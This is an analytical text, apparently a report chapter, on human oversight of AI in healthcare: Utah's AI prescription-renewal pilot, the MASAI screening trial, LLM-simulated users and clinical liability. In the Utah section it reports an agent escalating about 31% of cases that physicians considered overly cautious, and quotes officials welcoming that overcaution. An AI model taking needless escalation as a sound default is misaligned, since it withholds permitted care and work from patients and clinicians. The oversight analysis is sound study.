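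Part of the reason is that confidence only weakly predicted whether an answer was right. When one answer was right and another wrong, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time. Agreement among raters was higher for the right one 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

Showing raters the AI's suggestions reduced the possible gain from routing. When raters saw Sonnet's top three answers, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong, but rose on questions it got right. Although the comparison was not randomised, it fits the evidence on automation bias. If a clinic trains a router on physicians' unaided answers and then shows them the AI's proposal, the router will overestimate how many errors they will correct.

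These raters were not experts, and a physician can open a chart or phone the patient, so she may add more than they did. But Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and AI made mistakes, which should favour combining the two. A clinic that plans to route cases should compare the results with those of the AI alone and the physician alone before assuming any gain.

### One radiologist or two

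Routing worked much better in a large trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that usual practice or to screening in which an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists saw the AI's score and, on higher-risk scans, its marks on suspicious areas.

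Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI arrangement cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. Radiologists found 338 cancers with it (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 without it (5.0 per 1,000). The false-positive rate was nearly the same, at 1.5% with AI and 1.4% without.

Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused illness, so finding more does not by itself show that women are better off. For this reason, Gommers and colleagues reported interval cancers, diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one was due, in the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without AI, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's requirement that the AI arrangement be no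 more than 20% worse, but does not establish that the arrangement prevents interval cancers. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

A second reader prevents little harm on a scan that is very unlikely to show cancer, so by the basic rule their time is better spent elsewhere. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial provides no direct evidence about letting an AI clear patients alone. The effect of the routing also can't be separated from the effect of the marks. The trial used the same AI system and a fairly experienced group of radiologists throughout, and a service with other software or newer staff might do less well.

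### Utah's renewal pilot

The company Doctronic has used an AI agent to renew prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. The agent does much the same job as the one in the invented clinic. The patient proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle. The agent checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness, and recommends renewal or escalates the case to a physician. It must escalate if the information conflicts or the case is too complex, and it can't renew controlled substances.

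In the pilot's first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9% the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Physicians thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious. The table scales these percentages to 1,000 requests, though the actual sample was small.

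| Agent's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87 |

The agent's sorting seems to be informative. It matched physicians in 85% of requests, while a program that recommended every renewal would have matched them in about 74%, assuming physicians would have renewed all 87 of the "overly cautious" cases. A 31% rate of unnecessary escalation is also not clearly too high. In the invented clinic, it is right to send blood thinner proposals to the physician even though 98% of those reviewed are correct. Utah's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

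### Why agreement is not accuracy

The 91% figure alone doesn't give the agent's error rate, because physicians who decline a recommendation may be catching an error or rejecting a sound proposal. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the share of errors physicians catch, and *f* is the share of sound proposals they reject, then the share of recommendations they decline is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. If they catch 60% of errors and reject 5% of sound proposals, declining 9% of recommendations implies an error rate of about 7%. If they catch 30% and reject 1%, it implies about 28%. If they reject 9% of sound proposals, the agent may have made no errors.

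The physicians also judged each case on the information the agent gathered. If that information left out a fainting spell, the pilot would probably record that the physician agreed with the agent. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether to require access to patients' existing health records. A reviewer who could open the full record would be more likely to find good reasons to disagree.

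The approval figure rose from 91% to 97% after a second physician reviewed the cases the first had not approved. Approval by either physician counted, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The second physician must have approved about two-thirds of the disputed cases, since the share without approval fell from 9% to 3%.

If the second physician had reviewed every recommendation and also declined 9%, both physicians would have declined the same 3%, at least one would have declined 15%, and both would have approved the other 85%. The same opinions therefore support a figure of 97% if the pilot requires one approval and 85% if it requires two. On these assumptions, the two physicians would agree in 88% of cases. This is consistent with slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, which report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. It suggests that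 the agent decides much as a typical reviewer does and may make the same mistakes.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They can find faults the company needs to fix, and their disagreements with the agent are informative because they had little reason to invent them. Their agreement is weaker evidence, since they work for a company that needs high agreement to move to the next phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that the company rated every reported disagreement between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Those ratings don't cover errors that the agent and the physician both missed. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which could measure more if the evaluators saw some cases without the agent's recommendation and some with planted errors.

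### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

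The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They concluded that the pilot already met the standard of care.

That reply reasonably answers the fear that an AI was prescribing alone in April. But it depends on the physicians' check working well, which agreement rates can't show, and it doesn't settle whether the check can safely end later. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence. It wanted evaluators to count missed clinical problems, medication errors, and wrong approvals and denials, and to look for worse results in underserved groups.

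### What happens after phase one

Accounts of the later phases differ. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires physicians to keep reviewing every decision in the second phase, but after the prescription has gone out.

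| Phase | Original agreement | Physician's position |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients, reviewed before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Approver |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients, reviewed afterwards | Auditor of every case |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals, reviewed monthly | Auditor of a sample |

The state has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions and the office's approval before it can enter phase two, so a good record on blood pressure tablets doesn't count towards antidepressants. The state also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. Even if reviewers found no serious errors in 250 prescriptions and missed none, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%.

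The pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on its first seven months. Its initial term ran to October 2026, and extending it requires a state decision. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme, but it is unclear whether any group of drugs has moved to phase two.

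Newer pilots in Utah have stricter terms. Legion Health must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in its first phase and more than 99% in its second, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*. Doctronic's figures, 91% and 97%, would both fall short, and Doctronic's own terms list physician agreement as a benchmark without setting a pass mark. However, a company can also reach a high pass mark by choosing lenient reviewers. A pilot of AI prescriptions for acne makes this harder by having a physician chosen by the medical board oversee the reviews.

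In phase three, if physicians check 10% of renewals and catch 60% of the errors in them, they will find 6% of all wrong renewals, often after the patient has started the tablets. The state can use a sample that size to detect that the agent is getting worse, but an individual patient's protection would have to come almost entirely from the agent escalating the case, or from a pharmacist or the patient asking for a physician.

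## Simulating the workflow before it is used

Utah is testing its renewal workflow on real patients. A clinic can find some faults in its own workflow before using it on patients by simulating it, which means running past or invented cases through a model of the process. To represent the people in the workflow, a designer can draw each response at random from chosen probabilities, such as a 60% chance that the physician catches a wrong proposal. Alternatively, a language model can play the person as a simulated user, which reads what the agent writes and replies to it.

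Random draws are easy to run, and anyone can inspect the assumptions behind them, but they cover only the responses the designer listed. A simulated user can answer a question nobody anticipated, but it is hard to know whether a real patient or clinician would have given the same answer.

### Drawing each response from probabilities

The program simulates one request at a time for the invented renewal clinic. One random draw decides whether the proposal is wrong, and a second decides whether the physician rejects it. If she does, a third decides whether the request ends with a correct order. As in the earlier example, *e* and *f* are 5%, *c* is 60% and *r* is 90%. The program counts the bad outcomes after 1,000 requests, then repeats the whole run thousands of times.

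The runs average about 28 bad outcomes per 1,000 requests. The review formula gives this average without any simulation, but the runs also show the spread, with about 95% of them falling between 18 and 38. A clinic could see 20 bad outcomes in one pilot of 1,000 requests and 35 in the next, even if nothing about the workflow had changed.

Simulation is most useful when one step changes the conditions for another. For example, a long phone call makes the queue grow, so the physician hurries and her catch rate falls. A formula with fixed rates leaves out this effect, but a program can follow it minute by minute.

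A study of SNAP, the US federal food assistance programme, shows how to use such a simulation when nobody knows the true rates. SNAP sometimes pays households too much or too little, and from October 2027, states with a payment error rate of 6% or more must pay part of the benefits themselves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) used federal records of errors that auditors had found in real cases to simulate whether a staff check before payment could bring 26 states and the District of Columbia below 6%.

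It compared three designs:

- **Risk scores.** Staff search the cases that a statistical model ranks as most likely to contain an error. Checking one part of a case, such as earned income, takes 10 minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.
- **AI flags.** A language model reads the case file and points to specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors it could detect, and one flag in five is false. Checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and staff correct 80% of the real errors flagged.
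- **Both.** Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags. For this design, the program drew 200 sets of flags and corrections for each household.

Risk scores alone brought 25 of the 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, AI flags alone brought 19, and the combination brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

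The AI system in this study is hypothetical, so its 80% detection rate is a guess. Chohlas-Wood therefore ran a sensitivity test, varying one assumption at a time to see how much the result changed.

| Assumption | Values tried | Below 6% with AI flags alone | Below 6% with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of detectable errors the AI flags | 60%, 80%, 100% | 17, 19, 21 | 25, 26, 27 |
| Share of flagged errors staff correct | 60%, 80%, 100% | 17, 19, 21 | 24, 26, 27 |
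| Kinds of error the AI can detect | Narrow, main, broad | 14, 19, 27 | 25, 26, 27 |

With AI flags alone, detection and correction matter equally, because an error is fixed only if the AI flags it and a person corrects it. Lowering either rate to 60% cuts the share of detectable errors fixed from 64% to 48%. The kinds of error the AI can detect matter much more. If an applicant never mentioned a job, the documents may contain no trace of it, and then even a perfect reader could not flag the omission. A state considering AI flags alone should first find out how many of its errors are visible in its files, which would be more useful than testing the model's accuracy again.

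Human correction matters slightly more than detection in the combined design, though the difference is only one jurisdiction. Correction matters more because staff who fail to fix a flagged error do not search that case again.

Changing one assumption at a time also misses the combined effect of changing several. If detection and correction both fell to 60%, only 36% of detectable errors would be fixed. Unlike most real staff, the simulated staff never make a correct case wrong, and they work equally well however long the queue is.

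The renewal clinic can run the same kind of test on its own unknown rates. Suppose it thinks *c* lies between 40% and 80%, *f* between 1% and 10%, and *r* between 70% and 95%.

| Rate varied | Range | Bad outcomes per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (*c*) | 40% to 80% | 37 to 19 |
| False rejection rate (*f*) | 1% to 10% | 24 to 33 |
| Repair rate (*r*) | 70% to 95% | 43 to 24 |

Here the repair rate, *r*, is as important to measure as the catch rate, *c*, though a clinic might not have thought to measure it. Which rate matters more depends on how uncertain the clinic is about each. If it already knew that *r* was between 88% and 92%, varying *r* within that range would change the result by only about three bad outcomes, and the clinic should focus on measuring *c*.

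### Having a language model play the person

HAS-Bench, the set of tests built on the HAS-Framework graph, uses GPT-4.1 to simulate users. Wu and colleagues gave 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining to agents running on five models. Each agent worked alone and then with a simulated user, who could answer questions, comment on drafts and authorise actions. Adding the simulated user raised the share of tasks completed by 8.4 percentage points on average. On 35 tasks that involved a protected action, the share with no unauthorised action rose by 26.9 percentage points.

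GPT-4.1's task completion rate rose by 16.9 points with a partner, while that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly. Part of the safety gain probably came from the test's design, since an agent working alone had nobody to ask for permission. The gain suggests that agents often asked when they could, but it does not show that a person would have refused a bad request.

In a further test on 145 coding and research tasks, the simulated person volunteered information at a fixed point instead of waiting for questions. This turned 27 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to information that came too early, repeated what the agent knew or distracted it. Each task ran only once, so some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance.

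The simulated person's personality also affected how often the agent succeeded. With the task, agent and permissions held fixed, switching between three personalities changed the success rate by 63 points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but by less than 7 in the customer service tasks.

The 8.4 points are therefore not an estimate of what a physician would add to a clinic. Wu and colleagues chose and adapted the tasks so that the agent would need something from a person. GPT-4.1 played the people, served as one of the agents and judged results. All five models are now old, and a newer agent might need less help or make better use of it.

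The results show that adding a person can make an agent fail at something it had managed before, so a designer has to test each form of participation. All the authorisation tasks were safe when the simulated person could only authorise or veto actions, compared with about half when the person could only answer questions or only comment. This finding probably generalises, because an agent cannot get permission if the workflow gives the person no way to grant it.

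### How simulated users differ from real people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about patients. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what care they would seek and which conditions they suspected. Some participants could consult one of three language models, all now old. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

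The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, while none of the three groups of real people who used a model exceeded about 44%. The models scored 56% when given the whole scenario directly, so on this question the simulated patients reproduced almost none of the difficulty that real people had. Real people often left out some of the relevant information, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely.

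The simulated patients were also too consistent. Each of the 30 combinations of scenario and model ran ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients were right every time or wrong every time. They also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and the two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

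Customer service studies found similar problems. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 tasks to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated users tended to give names and order numbers immediately and to go along with the agent's mistakes. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

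In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made an agent look worse than it was on the hardest tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. Some of this pattern may be due to chance, because they sorted the tasks by the simulated users' results over five runs, and an agent that failed a task all five times would probably do a little better on another try. Switching only the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

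Simulated users also represented some groups better than others. In the same study, the agent succeeded on 51% of tasks from white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39% of tasks from Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 12 percentage points for the first group and 20 for the second. A clinic that tested its agent only with simulated patients might not notice that it served some real patients badly.

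The lack of variety is clearest in psychiatric questionnaires. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients simulated by 17 models with real respondents who had the same total scores, and found that the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a depression questionnaire, real people with high scores answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models gave that answer to at most 4.5%. An interviewing agent that assumed every symptom was present would therefore do well when tested on these simulated patients.

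Most simulated users also can't give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in a widely used customer service test, the simulated user ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal. A real patient may stop replying halfway through or decide she doesn't want the tablets.

There is less evidence about simulated clinicians. *SimClinician* (2025), a testbed for mental health diagnosis, reduces the clinician's response to accepting, overriding or deferring the AI's advice. Those three options are enough for a model based on measured rates, but a language model playing the clinician would have to reproduce subtler effects. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), for example, physicians who had been right on their own resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% when it had one.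 *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives reason to doubt that language models can reproduce such effects. Models had trouble reproducing how people changed their minds, and adding demographic and personality details did not help much. For now, a clinic would do better to draw its physicians' responses from measured rates and use language models only to simulate patients.

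### What calibration achieves

Developers often check a simulated patient by asking clinicians whether its replies are plausible. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations and mostly approved of them. Clinicians can catch invented symptoms this way, but they can miss that the patients as a group are far too alike, because each conversation may still be plausible. Detecting this similarity requires data from real people. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses human actors for comparison because privacy rules make real consultations hard to obtain.

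Telling simulated users to behave more like people can make them less realistic. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a prompt to reflect their findings, some features of the simulated users moved closer to those of people, but the overall match got worse. They tested only 50 tasks, and a better prompt may exist.

Real data help more, though unevenly. In *The Average Patient*, giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) trained a system on real conversations to write instructions for simulated users. The gap between an agent's success rate with simulated users and with real ones shrank from 21 points to 12 with one underlying model, stayed at 9 or 10 with another, and grew from 21 to more than 30 with a third, small model. Simulated users who sounded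 more human did not reliably produce more realistic results, so a clinic has to compare simulated and real users on outcomes as well as style.

### What simulation can decide and what needs real clinicians

Simulation is good at exposing failures. *PATIENTAGENTBENCH* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran agents based on ten models through the same 1,200 patient scenarios, which would be slow and sometimes dangerous with real patients. Pass rates for judging urgency ranged from 32% to 88%, and agents often carried out an administrative request without asking about symptoms. If an agent books a routine appointment for a cooperative simulated patient with chest pain, the clinic has good reason to fix the agent before real patients use it. Passing the same test is weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because real patients may not mention the pain.

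Simulation can also narrow the choice between designs. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* used an AI judge on 20 invented cases to choose a design for its treatment-planning agent, then tested the agent with patient actors. The judge preferred the AI's plans to the reference plans 75–95% of the time, which the paper attributes partly to a known bias towards AI-written text. The absolute scores were therefore of little use, but the judge could still help compare AI designs. Kantharuban and Mueller did not test whether better-calibrated simulated users rank agents in the same order as real users do, so a clinic should repeat close comparisons with a different simulated user and then with people.

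Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulation for the broad comparison and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The renewal clinic could simulate 1,000 requests under two designs and then ask 50 volunteers to try both. If the volunteers' results reverse the simulated ranking, and the difference is too large to be chance, the clinic should trust the volunteers' results.

The designer has to put the physicians' own *c*, *f* and *r*, and the time they take, into the simulation, so the simulation cannot be used to find them. A simulation also leaves out habits that nobody has noticed. At Penda Health, for example, clinicians took notes late, which made some of the AI's alerts come too late. A designer who had not watched them work would have simulated alerts that arrived in time.

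A simulation also cannot show whether patients end up healthier, because its builders would have to assume an answer. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues could not settle that question even with thousands of real patients.

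## Assigning responsibility

A simulation can estimate how many wrong renewals will reach patients, but it can't determine who should be held responsible for them. In the earlier example, the renewal agent's summary omits a high potassium result, the physician approves a drug that raises potassium, and the patient ends up in hospital. Asking who was responsible could mean any of four things.

One question is who caused the harm. The agent's omission and the physician's approval both contributed, and so did whoever decided she would work from a summary. A second is who must answer for it, by explaining to the patient what happened and putting it right. A third is who is legally liable, which usually means who pays. The last is who could have prevented it. The person who chose the contents of the summary could have prevented every injury of this kind, while the physician might have prevented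 only this one, by opening the chart.

The answers often differ. Software can cause harm, but it can't apologise or pay damages. A clinic can be liable for an employee's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong. For someone designing a workflow, the power to prevent harm matters most, because deciding who pays does not by itself make the potassium result appear on the screen.

### A test for each human node

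A person could have changed an outcome only if they had the information, time, competence and authority to do so. These conditions resemble the ones van de Sande and colleagues set for meaningful oversight. Here they serve as a test of a particular decision.

| Condition | Question | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Could she see, or quickly find, the fact that made the output wrong? | Developer and clinic |
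| Time | Did she have as long as a proper check takes? | Clinic |
| Competence | Would a typical colleague with the same training have recognised the error? | Clinic and clinician |
| Authority | Could she stop or change the action without being punished for it? | Clinic, and developer through the software's permissions |

If any condition fails, most of the responsibility should move to whoever controlled that condition, who may still be the clinician. A physician who skipped the training, or who had ten free minutes and never opened the chart, can't plead ignorance. The test then applies to the earlier decision to skip the training or leave the chart unopened.

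Judging a clinician's competence requires comparing them with colleagues, because a missed result looks obvious once a patient has been harmed. In the experiment with AI-drafted messages, 15 of 20 physicians failed to notice a child's diabetic ketoacidosis. It would be unfair to blame any one of the 15 for being unusually careless, but the result is still alarming, and a clinic that knows about it should add another safeguard.

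Across a large group of errors, the clinic can estimate how much each condition contributes. On the invented curve from earlier, a physician catches 23% of wrong proposals in 30 seconds and 60% in two minutes, and could never spot more than 80% from her screen. If the clinic allows her 30 seconds, she misses 77 of every 100 wrong proposals. Twenty of those were undetectable from the screen, and she would have caught another 37 with two minutes. Only the remaining 20 could be attributed to her own skill or attention, and a typical colleague would miss about as many. The clinic can't tell from this calculation which group a particular miss belongs to, but retraining her would address about a quarter of the problem at most.

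### When blame falls on the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

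Elish's 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*, draws on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had seldom practised. Elish does not dispute that operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, but argues that accounts centred on those mistakes leave out the people who designed the light or decided how much practice pilots would get.

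Tom Lawton and colleagues similarly warned in the *Future Healthcare Journal* in 2024 that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. Just as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine, a clinician who has to accept or reject each recommendation may draw legal claims away from the company that built the system, even though she didn't design it and can't inspect how it works. This concept concerns who ends up paying, so it is narrower than Elish's, which covers blame of every kind.

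Adding more agents could make both problems worse. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles and found concern that nobody can trace an error through several interacting agents. They also cite research in which people working with AI teams tended to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole got credit for successes. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that developers, hospitals and regulators can each place responsibility elsewhere because nobody agrees on what "agentic" means.

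### The case for a named professional

Clinics still have reasons to put a clinician's name on an order. A harmed patient or a pharmacist with doubts about a dose needs a specific person to ask. If responsibility is spread over a hospital, a software company and its suppliers, each can refer the patient to the others. A clinician also has reason to refuse an unsafe order, because she could lose her licence and has a duty to the patient that a software company may not share.

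The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses this reasoning in its account of the state's prescribing pilots. It says that a physician's name on every refill means an accountable practitioner is behind each order. Companies must also give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional, and patients can complain about a practitioner to the licensing division.

These are good reasons to name somebody, but most of them depend on the named person being able to act. The threat of losing her licence can't make a physician catch an error she had no way to see. It may instead make her reject more correct proposals or leave the job. A clinic could keep much of the benefit of naming her by making her responsible for explaining what happened and arranging follow-up care, while the organisation pays for failures in conditions it controls. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to shift liability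 in this direction. But a clinician who is never liable for mistakes may check less carefully, so she should still answer for errors she had a fair chance to catch.

### How mock jurors judge clinicians

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how members of the public might judge clinicians who use AI, publishing their experiment in the *Journal of Nuclear Medicine* in 2021. Each of the 2,000 US adults who took part read one of four versions of a story in which an AI advised a physician on treatment. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

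When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care were not similarly protected. Participants therefore never judged following the AI to be clearly worse than overriding it. This surprised lawyers who had expected departures from standard care to be the main risk.

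In radiology, the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI was clearer. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In some versions, the AI had also missed the abnormality, while in others it had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed.

| Case | Sided with the patient when the AI also missed it | Sided with the patient when the AI found it |
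|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Cancer | 64% | 79% |

Participants sided with the patient about as often when the radiologist had agreed with the AI as when no AI was used, but considerably more often when the radiologist had disagreed with it. In further versions, participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. When they knew that half of its alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 73% to about 49%. The effect was smaller in the cancer case.

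These results suggest that the endocrinologist in the *BMJ* article had reason to fear overriding the AI. They also suggest that liability can change the rates in a workflow model. A clinician who expects to be punished for overriding correct advice has a reason to accept more advice, right or wrong, so *f* and *c* would both fall. Clinics should keep a dated record of how often the AI raises false alarms, because that rate could affect how a jury views a reasonable override.

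But the participants read short summaries on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. Many malpractice claims also end without a trial. Both experiments described patients who had been harmed, so they can't show how people would judge the same decision if it had turned out well. The experiments are better evidence about how blame shifts between versions of a case than about a physician's chance of losing in court.

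### The EU's rules on oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals and other organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

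The law therefore covers information, competence and authority, but neither article mentions time. "Support" might include it, and a physician with eight seconds per proposal probably couldn't interpret the output properly. Still, a hospital could document her training and override button without recording how many cases she has to review. The two articles place duties on the developer and the hospital but don't establish who is liable when oversight fails.

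Neither article's requirements apply yet, because an amending regulation signed on 8 July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards.

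Older compliance guides may give the wrong date. In June, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues still told hospitals to prepare for August 2026 (*The EU AI Act*, 2026). They also cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready, and note that fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### US device and malpractice law

Under US law, whether AI software is a medical device depends partly on whether the clinician can review its advice. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts software from device regulation if it displays or analyses medical information, supports a health professional's decisions, and does not analyse medical images or certain signals. The professional must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

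The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, relaxing its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation. The requirement for independent review remains because it is in the statute. This requirement overlaps with the test's conditions on information and time, but it concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a product can qualify even if the physicians who use it seldom review anything.

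An agent that sends renewals to a pharmacy by itself does not fit the exemption well, because no professional reviews its advice first. It is unclear whether the FDA will act. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing Politico, reported that the agency had taken no position on the Utah pilot and described the issue as outside its purview.

To win a malpractice suit in the US, a patient generally has to show that the physician owed them a duty, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent physician in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. In *JAMA* in 2019, W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen argued that this standard encourages physicians to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, because standard care is the safest choice legally.

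Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe a "double bind", in which physicians are responsible both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Taken literally, this overstates physicians' legal liability. A patient still has to show that a competent colleague would have acted differently, not merely that the AI turned out to be right. But the mock-juror results suggest that the AI's advice can affect what people think a competent colleague would have done.

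Patients can also sue organisations. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and in many US states for its own unsafe arrangements, which could include an impossible workload. Claims against developers have been harder in the US, partly because courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. A new EU directive counts software as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Contracts can change who ultimately pays, so in a 2024 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha advised hospitals to negotiate these terms before buying AI tools.

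### Signatures without decisions

Health insurance provides a clear example of people signing decisions they did not really make. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the US insurer Cigna used to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files.

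Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected about 60,000 claims in a month. Reviewing those claims for two minutes each would have taken 2,000 hours, roughly a full year's work. Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that patients had already received the care. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to proceed.

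At an average of 1.2 seconds per case, the doctors can't have judged each patient's medical need. In a workflow model, a reviewer like this has a catch rate of about zero, whatever their job title or licence. The rejections may still have been correct, since a mismatch between two codes may be a good reason to refuse payment.

A reviewer can also have enough time but too little authority. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. STAT reported in 2023 that managers at a UnitedHealth subsidiary had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's prediction. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota let breach-of-contract claims proceed, noting that the insurance documents described decisions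 as made by clinical staff and physicians and did not mention AI.

The complaint says that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That isn't the algorithm's error rate, because very few patients appealed and those with strong cases were probably more likely to do so.

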